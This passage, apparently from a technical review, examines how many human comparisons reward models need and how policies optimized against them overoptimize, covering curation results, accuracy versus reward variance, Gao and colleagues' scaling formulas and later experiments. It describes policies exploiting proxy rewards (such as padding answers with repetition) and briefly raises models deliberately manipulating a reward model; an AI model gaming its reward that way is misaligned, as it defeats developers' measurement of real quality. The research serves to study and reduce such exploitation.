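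For the same total number of solutions, more questions always worked better than more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger when the reward model had to choose among 64 solutions. Improvement was close to linear in the number of questions. The labels recorded correctness rather than human preference, so a reward model for essays may behave differently. But the result makes sense for preference data too, because a reward model learns little about new problems from a fortieth solution to the same one. The result is also consistent with the overfitting Ouyang and colleagues found when they treated overlapping pairs from one ranking as independent.

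### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

The learning curves are based on the assumption that additional comparisons are as good as the earlier ones, which isn't safe when merging datasets found online. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labeled by language models. When they added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data, the reward model did no better on benchmarks than before.

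To curate the data, annotators first checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. The team then found unchecked pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong, and had language models label them using the human-checked pairs as examples. After eight rounds covering about a million pairs, the team filtered the remaining millions automatically by checking whether reward models and language models agreed with the existing labels.

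With curated data, scores rose steadily as the dataset grew. A reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion, after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the collection. That figure doesn't reflect the work of curating the collection. Still, the result suggests that bad comparisons limited the earlier open reward models more than a shortage of comparisons did.

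Some of the discarded pairs had systematically wrong labels. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs and added the pairs back, scores improved again, which would not have happened if the labels had been random.

In smaller experiments on a single round of curation, the team measured what each kind of labor contributed. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3. How the annotators worked mattered even more than their presence. In a separate comparison:

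| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools, under the full protocol | 74.2 |

The bottom two rows differ by about 2 points. At the rate of one point per doubling, gaining 2 points would take roughly four times as many comparisons, though a benchmark average is a different measure from accuracy on held-out comparisons. Showing annotators only the two answers added less than half a point here, and many preference datasets were collected in roughly this way.

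### Why the same accuracy can hide different reward models

Accuracy averages over a test set, while optimization concentrates on a small part of the possible answers. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70% of a dataset's pairs. A reward model that measures only length would be 70% accurate on that dataset. The formula from Bai and colleagues gives the same accuracy for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 29,000 comparisons. If each model picked its highest-scoring answer from 1,000 samples, the length model would pick a rambling one, while the other would presumably pick one worth reading.

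Real reward models are much less crude, but they have the same kind of weakness. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model from Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly matching the 84.1% of the time that human evaluators preferred it. When the edits also made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

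Accuracy also tends to be lowest on high-scoring answers, which a policy produces more often as it is trained to raise its score. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they looked only at pairs in which both answers had high scores, and dropped further as they raised the threshold. Two good answers are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the training data contain few such pairs.

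RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark, quickly became the standard test of reward models, and the best models soon scored above 90%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that going from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent improvement on seven other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data, so they may well have shared many of their errors.

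### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that reward models of moderate accuracy, not the most accurate ones, produced the best policies. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions. The result held for all three types of reward model they tested, which were trained on human feedback to score relevance, factuality and completeness.

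This is weak evidence for a general paradox. To obtain reward models of different accuracy, Chen and colleagues stopped training after different numbers of steps, between 2 and 5,730, so the experiment did not vary the number of comparisons. It also used only one dataset, with 3,853 training questions. The main problem is that they scored the policies' answers with three other reward models whose own accuracy was between 70% and 78%, about the same as that of the best reward models under test. A policy can therefore lose points for correct answers that the scoring models rate wrongly.

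Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this by using a standard of quality that was known exactly. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold reward model. They also measured how much gold reward a policy gained when optimized against the proxy, as a share of what it gained when optimized against the gold reward itself.

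More accurate proxies generally produced better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. All the labels were simulated, and some of the gold reward models were trained on many flipped labels, so the exact correlations would probably not carry over to human preferences.

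The comparisons a test set should contain depend on the optimization method. Accuracy predicted policy quality best on comparisons between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between top and middling answers for PPO. PPO had no KL penalty in these experiments and moved the policy further, which may be why accuracy among the best answers mattered more. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy falls among those answers. A developer with few comparisons could easily have a test set that predicts policy quality well for best-of-16 but poorly for a long PPO run.

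Wen, Lou and colleagues also found that, for the same number of labels, a test set with several answers per prompt predicted policy quality better than one with two. Hou and colleagues recommend the opposite for training data. The two results are compatible because a reward model needs varied data to learn from, while a test has to measure whether it can pick the best of many answers to the same prompt.

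Loss is another way to judge a reward model. Unlike accuracy, it penalizes a mistake more when the model is confident. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence in their simulated experiments that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization about equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data.

### How a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, learn from differences between the scores of the policy's answers. If every answer that the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score, none stands out and each update is tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, built a theory on this observation. They measure the spread of scores by the reward variance, which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers, y and y′, that the policy writes to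 the same prompt:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while variance depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose that the possible scores run from −1 to 1, and a reward model gives the policy's usual answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order. It uses the rest of the scale only for gibberish and for brilliant answers that the policy almost never writes. The policy learns almost nothing from this reward model, even though the model is perfectly accurate, because the usual answers all get nearly the same score.

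Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on the training time that a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount. The limit applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward, and it grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the first updates small. That alone would not prove that training is slow, because the updates might grow quickly once the policy began to move. The new step in the proof is that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives of the objective small, which rules out rapid growth.

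A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to improve a policy, while a very inaccurate one can work fast. In their example, the inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than everything else and ranks almost no other pair correctly. The policy soon learns to produce that answer, provided it already does so occasionally. The proof that an inaccurate model can work fast uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, which no real language model has.

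To test the theory in practice, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels and the gold reward. The reward models' training sets used the same prompts, but the answers came from either the policy itself or UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing their variance.

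| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

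The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, some of the learned reward models worked better than the gold reward model. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations rest on about half a dozen reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to raise gold reward, and they note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

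These results don't make an inaccurate reward model safe, because the theory describes how fast a policy improves early in training, and exploitation usually comes later. When Razin and colleagues continued training against the learned reward models, gold reward leveled off sooner than it did when they trained against the gold reward model, and it could begin to fall. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given level of gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. A developer planning a short run might reasonably accept lower accuracy in exchange for higher variance, but that would be risky for a long run.

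Someone choosing among the table's reward models by their accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one with 76.2%, which was trained on none of the policy's own answers. On the answers that the policy actually writes, this model was right only 58.7% of the time, the lowest figure in the table. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause exploitation. Every training set had the same number of prompts, so the difference came entirely from whose answers the comparisons contained.

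Wen, Lou and colleagues got a less clear result. Testing reward models on the policy's own answers made accuracy a slightly better predictor for PPO but a worse one for best-of-n. Their result probably differs because their ten reward models all trained on the same answers and differed only in label noise. No model covered the policy's answers better than the others, so testing on those answers could not reveal differences in coverage.

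### Best-of-n rewards accuracy more than PPO does

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so their spread doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which helps explain why accuracy predicts its results better. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style, reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores brought larger best-of-n gains in coding and mathematics.

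Improving a reward model helps policy training less than it helps best-of-n sampling. Hou and colleagues replaced a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. Results in mathematics, science and coding improved, but the gains from PPO were much smaller than those from best-of-n. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. They suspect the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels. Bigger policies also gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy but 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy.

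A developer also can't make up for a limited reward model by giving the policy more prompts to practice on. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout PPO, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that performance dropped when they raised the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of good prompts. These prompts come without human judgments, so adding them gives the policy more chances to raise its reward without making the reward more reliable.

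*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, has the clearest side-by-side test of best-of-n and PPO. Some of its reward models came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. These models scored well on the benchmark and worked well for best-of-n, but they lagged behind in PPO. Six other reward models, trained largely on model-labeled comparisons, had neither mismatch. Their benchmark scores spanned nearly 9 points, from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies PPO produced with them differed by less than 1 point, scoring between 59.5 and 60.4. The 3 or 4 points of accuracy gained from a tenfold larger dataset could therefore make no visible difference to an ordinary PPO run, even if they would allow a developer to optimize further before the answers got worse.

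## What happens to true quality when a policy is optimized against a reward model trained on few comparisons?

In simulated experiments, Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that training the reward model on more comparisons let gold reward climb higher and lose less after its peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, gold reward hardly rose, however far optimization went. Later work also finds that more comparisons help, but gives little support to 2,000 as a general threshold. Gold reward models supplied the labels in all of these experiments.

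### Inside the 2022 experiment

The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers from the InstructGPT project. The proxy reward models also started from pretrained GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 100,000 labeled pairs to measure each reward model's validation loss and trained on up to 90,000. They trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters but left them out of the results because they did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

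For best-of-n, the team sampled a large pool of answers to each prompt and reused it to estimate the result for every smaller n. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of runs. They then shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means the answers are half a standard deviation better than the initial policy's average.

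One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the effect of optimization. The policy's first answer was a ramble about mussels and clams, with a gold score of −0.52. When a 12-million-parameter reward model ranked 10 answers, the top one was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, the top one was about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the top one was about a pothole. The gold model scored it slightly above the sponge, so even the gold reward is only a rough stand-in for quality. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

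### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measure the distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The square root also suits best-of-n sampling, because selection with a perfect reward model would raise gold reward roughly in proportion to d if scores are normally distributed and n is large. Under those conditions, the best of n samples beats the average by roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations, and the KL divergence is close to log n.

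With an imperfect reward model, the gold reward R followed one formula under best-of-n,

R = d(α − βd)

and another under PPO,

R = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the results. A larger α makes gold reward climb faster, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner. If β were zero, gold reward would keep rising in a straight line.

They also connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, with a slope steeper than α. They interpret the difference as the part of the optimization that selects outputs the reward model overrates by chance. They attribute the β term mostly to poor coverage. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

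The peak comes where the slope of the curve is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for PPO, which gives these results:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence where gold reward is back to zero | 4 times that of the peak | About 7.4 times that of the peak |

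(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold reward for best-of-n, but that expression is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The PPO peak is very sensitive to β. If α = 1 and β = 1/3, for example, gold reward peaks at 2.5, at a KL divergence of about 55 nats. Reducing β by a quarter doubles the peak to 5 and moves it to about 400 nats. Under best-of-n, the same change raises the peak by only a third and moves it to about 1.8 times the KL divergence. A small error in estimating β can therefore badly mislead someone who uses the PPO formula to decide when to stop optimizing.

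Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the curve continued as the formula predicted.

The PPO formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

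*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the PPO formula on methods that fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. These results support using d to describe how quality rises and then falls, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

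### Below and above 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. Under both best-of-n and PPO, more comparisons produced higher gold reward and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, they also tested every combination of dataset size and reward model size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a validation loss close to chance, and using them to choose the best of 1,000 answers yielded little gold reward. Above that number, all the reward models improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster.

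Surprisingly, the larger reward models did not need much less data to start improving. A model with 3 billion parameters has learned far more about language than one with 3 million, so it ought to need fewer examples to recognize a good answer. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and could be an artifact of the setup, so it is only weak evidence that a better base model doesn't lower the threshold.

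Near the threshold, the validation loss averaged across reward model sizes was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for chance. If the reward models' confidence matched how often they were right, these losses correspond to accuracies of at most about 56% and 64%. Near chance, loss falls with the square of the accuracy gained above 50%. A well-calibrated reward model with 53% accuracy would have a loss only about 0.002 below chance, so a plot of loss understates early learning. This may account for part of the apparent threshold, but not all of it, because gold reward after optimization also stayed low in the same range.

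A reward model trained on fewer comparisons also gets fewer updates, so the models with 2,000 comparisons may not have trained for long enough. To test this, Gao and colleagues made four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, which gives as many updates as one pass over 8,000. The loss fell only to 0.684 and gold reward did not change, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better. In this setup, the limiting factor was therefore the number of distinct comparisons.

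The team could not derive a formula for the effect of data from these results, because the coefficients followed no clean pattern as the number of comparisons changed. They had followed one when the team used 90,000 comparisons and varied the size of the reward model. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with size, and under PPO the team could use the same α for every size while β fell as the reward model grew. Someone with 5,000 comparisons can expect to gain from collecting 20,000, but can't use this experiment to calculate how much. A law for how peak gold reward grows with the number of comparisons came only in 2026, from Aouad and colleagues.

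Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. This suggests that a developer could estimate the safe amount of optimization on a small policy and use that estimate for a larger one. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are small by current standards.

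### The same ordering with noisier labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the data experiment with openly available models. Their policy and reward models came from the Pythia family, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. They trained the proxy reward models on up to 46,000 comparisons and mislabeled 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people.

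The results had the same ordering by dataset size. Under best-of-n, 44-million-parameter reward models trained on more comparisons produced higher gold reward. Under PPO, gold reward again fell as optimization continued. The team averaged over five reward models for best-of-n and three runs for PPO, so the ordering is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

Label noise made overoptimization easier to see. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Testing larger n would have taken a lot of compute, because generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts had already taken about 700 A100 GPU hours. The failure was obvious in some of the PPO policy's answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that the airport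 was a major hub for many airlines.

Coste and colleagues changed the base models, the prompts, the gold model and the noise level, so the direction of the data effect is fairly robust. They did not independently test the 2,000-comparison threshold. Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, WebGPT, where a language model answers questions using a web browser.

### Can validation loss tell a developer when to worry?

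Gao and colleagues hypothesized that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well. If so, a developer could measure the loss on a few thousand held-out comparisons instead of paying people to judge the policy at many stages of training. When the team plotted loss against gold reward at n = 1,000, reward models with similar losses tended to reach similar gold rewards, but they called the evidence weak. Most of the points were averages over several training runs, which hides any differences between individual reward models.

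Those differences can determine whether exploitation appears. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, without label noise, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The models' validation losses were nearly the same. Under best-of-n, the model with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer who kept the model with the lowest loss might well have chosen one that the policy would exploit.

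This result does not refute the hypothesis, because one team studied much larger differences in validation loss than the other. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons lowers the loss by about 0.03 and improves gold reward. Small variations in loss between reward models trained on the same data do little to predict how well each will withstand optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues similarly found that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization. Developers can therefore use validation loss to detect a dataset that is much too small, but it's a poor way to choose between reward models trained on that dataset.

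With the same data and the same amount of optimization, one reward model was not exploited and others were, so no exact number of comparisons separates safe reward models from exploitable ones. Coste and colleagues based their ensembles on this variation, combining the scores of several reward models trained on the same data.

### The KL penalty worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty, an obvious precaution when comparisons are scarce, affected gold reward in the same way as stopping optimization earlier. They tested penalties of different strengths with a policy and a reward model that each had 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence, gold reward was the same as without a penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy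 and gold.

Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to choosing when to stop optimizing, and a developer still has to find where gold reward peaks.

With 25% label noise and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. This is consistent with early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline in gold reward can also halt the policy well before that reward peaks.

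Neither result shows that penalties never help. Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also observed that PPO's built-in limit on each update, which slows the policy's drift, seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

### Does the figure of 2,000 apply to current models?

The precise number almost certainly does not hold today. It describes GPT-3 reward models trained on noiseless labels and one set of prompts, and even OpenAI's own experiments gave conflicting results about how it depended on model size. There are reasons to think the number could be either lower or higher today.

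The best evidence from recent base models comes from Aouad and colleagues, whose smallest reward model was a 600-million-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Peak gold reward under best-of-n rose smoothly as the number of comparisons increased from 600 to 300,000, with no sign of a threshold. The spacing of their ten dataset sizes implies that about three had roughly 2,000 comparisons or fewer, so a long flat stretch at the beginning would probably have been visible.

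The low end of this curve is hard to interpret. Every prompt in their data contributes 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covers only two prompts. The reward model makes a single pass through the data at 600 comparisons per update, so it gets one update from the smallest dataset and three from 1,800 comparisons. Hou and colleagues found that adding questions helps a reward model more than adding solutions to the same questions, so 600 comparisons on 600 different prompts might well have worked better. Aouad and colleagues also recorded only the highest gold reward over all values of n. Since n = 1 always gives a gain of zero, this measure can't go negative, however badly the reward model fails under heavy selection.

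In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran PPO with a dataset below the threshold. They trained 70-million-parameter reward models on preferences for just 1,000 instructions, making five passes over the data, and used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. In the first round of training, gold reward was positive for a while, then collapsed to negative values beyond about 200 nats. So 1,000 comparisons were enough to give the policy some useful direction, but far too few for a long optimization run.

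Wolf and colleagues then repeated the process, collecting 1,000 new comparisons on the latest policy's answers in each round. In the fourth round, they trained one reward model on all 4,000 comparisons and another on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all four rounds. Both datasets included answers from the same policies, so comparing them is a reasonably clean test of quantity. The larger dataset gave consistently higher gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But even the sample of 1,000 avoided the collapse seen in the first round, which used the same number of comparisons, so that difference must come from which answers the comparisons covered.

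The threshold could also be lower for a reward model that has already trained on comparisons from internet forums, as those of Bai and colleagues had. Such a model needs almost no human comparisons to beat chance, although it could still need many to withstand optimization. Easy tasks also need fewer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots made good progress with 700 human comparisons each.

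Errors in human labels raise the number of comparisons needed. Labelers who are right 77% of the time provide an estimated 0.22 bits per label, so matching 2,000 noise-free labels would take about 9,000 human ones. This is probably an overestimate, because people make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where the wrong choice misleads a reward model less. Still, a developer should expect to need more than 2,000 ordinary human labels to match the result the simulation got with 2,000.

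More capable policies could also change the shape of the curves. The formulas describe policies that drift toward whatever the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They advised caution in extrapolating from the formulas, which might not hold for models that can.

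## How much optimization can a given number of comparisons support?

In theory, the amount of optimization a dataset can support grows only with the logarithm of its size. Aouad and colleagues proved this in 2026 for an idealized model of answers and comparisons, and their experiments with simulated labels produced a curve of the predicted shape. The largest possible gain in gold reward grows even more slowly, as the square root of that logarithm. Their law describes the height of the peak but doesn't explain why gold reward falls afterward. Statistical theory about coverage is more useful for explaining the fall, though it also assumes idealized labels.

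### A model in which every answer is independent

The model has a large, fixed collection of possible answers. Each answer's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a randomly chosen fraction p of the answers is suitable. If p = 1, every answer suits every prompt, so a comparison for one prompt is useful for all of them. If p = 0.001, only one answer in a thousand suits each prompt, and most of the dataset is irrelevant to it.

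The dataset has M comparisons between answers from this collection, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the gold rewards nor the prompts to come. The starting policy picks answers without regard to gold reward, so its answers are average. The optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, but it can move at most K nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

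σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the limit. Extra comparisons can't raise that limit when K is the smaller term, and extra optimization can't raise it when log(1 + 2pM) is.

### Why the gain can't be larger

The proof treats the two terms separately. For K, start with a policy that ignores gold reward. The gold reward of its chosen answer varies around the average with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much the average of any quantity can rise when its distribution changes by K nats. Applying it to the gold reward multiplied by a positive number t gives

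gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so their sum is σ√(2K). The argument doesn't involve comparisons, so the limit applies even to a policy optimized directly against gold reward.

The proof handles comparisons by counting the answers they involve, and M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because the gold rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of those on average. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

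This argument assumes access to the exact gold reward of every compared answer, although a comparison shows only which of two answers won. The upper bound is therefore the same for noisy labels as for perfect ones, even though a policy will get closer to it with perfect labels.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a dataset that comes reasonably close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, so 2,000 comparisons are enough for 63 answers (1,953 pairs). If the labels are noiseless, the complete ranking is then known. The policy draws a random subset of up to e^K suitable answers and picks the highest-ranked one, which is best-of-n with a ranking in place of a reward model. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough answers. When p = 1 and the budgets are large, the ceiling is at most about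 1.4 times this method's gain.

The best of 63 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.3σ above the mean. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the most that 2,000 noiseless comparisons can achieve is therefore between 2.3σ and the ceiling of 4.07σ.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

The table gives the ceiling when K is large enough not to matter. It also gives the KL divergence at which the two terms in the bound are equal, and the n at which best-of-n sampling reaches it.

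| Share of suitable answers, p | Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Matching KL divergence | Matching n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.07σ | 8.3 nats | about 11,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 5.08σ | 12.9 nats | about 1.1 million |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1.79σ | 1.6 nats | about 12 |
| 0.001 | 200,000 | 3.46σ | 6.0 nats | about 1,100 |

With p = 1, a hundred times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only a quarter. With p = 0.001, the same increase nearly doubles it, because 2,000 comparisons contain only about four suitable answers for a given prompt, while 200,000 contain about 400. Extra data therefore raises the ceiling much more when comparisons carry over poorly from one prompt to another. A developer has no obvious way to measure p. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a simplified stand-in for how well preference data generalizes across prompts, and they don't estimate it.

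### Letting the KL budget grow with log(pM)

They recommend letting the budget K grow in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy improves less than the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Coverage gives an intuitive reason for the logarithm. Suppose optimization makes the policy's typical answers e^K times as likely as they were at the start. Then only about one in e^K of the starting policy's answers resembles them. If the dataset contains 2pM relevant answers from the starting policy, it probably includes no such answers once e^K is well above 2pM. Beyond that point, the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data.

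Under this advice, ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats, provided that pM is already large, but the advice doesn't give a stopping point because the starting number of nats depends on the unknown p. Even the figures for p = 1, the most permissive case, don't match the results of real training runs. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons, for which the formula gives 11.8 nats, but their final policies were still good at 14 and 18 nats. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 simulated comparisons, for which it gives 7.6 nats, but gold reward turned negative only beyond about 200 nats.

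Both teams used PPO, so their KL figures aren't strictly comparable with those for best-of-n. Still, a developer who stopped PPO at 7.6 nats might well have stopped much too early.

### How well the experiment supports the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, using reward models trained on their ten dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. To the peaks in gold reward they fitted curves of the form

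peak gain = a + b · f(M)

with four candidates for f. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the peaks that a curve accounts for.

| Proxy size | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

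With noiseless labels, √(log M) also fitted well for the larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones.

These results are strong evidence against growth as fast as √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well with noiseless labels and slightly better with noisy ones. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for both larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If we shift and stretch log M to meet √(log M) at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the gap never exceeds about 4% of the total rise.

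The experiment gives less information about the height of the ceiling, because a and b could take any value. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8.0 nats. With p = 1, K would therefore be the tighter limit for every dataset with more than about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not help a policy at the ceiling. The measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either the policies were well below the ceiling or p was far below 1.

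A more basic problem is that the theoretical model doesn't describe the experiment. It assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, so it predicts no gain in the experiment, where the test prompts and their answers were all new. The reward models did well on them because they had learned general features of good answers, and p represents this only crudely. For the same reason, 4.07σ isn't a hard limit for a real reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons. If it somehow learned from them exactly what makes an answer good, it could pick the best of a million answers that nobody had compared.

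Gold rewards are also only approximately normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues checked four prompts and found gold rewards skewed toward low scores on all four. Excellent answers are probably rarer than a normal distribution predicts, which would reduce the gain from choosing among thousands of answers.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts, because every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the number of comparisons always rose with the number of prompts.

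Aouad and colleagues also tried a second method, exponential tilting, and got very similar results. Tilting reweights the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt in favor of those with high proxy reward, which approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach. But it can only reweight answers that the starting policy sampled, while PPO can move a policy toward answers it would almost never have written. The team did not test PPO or use human labels, and lists both as future work.

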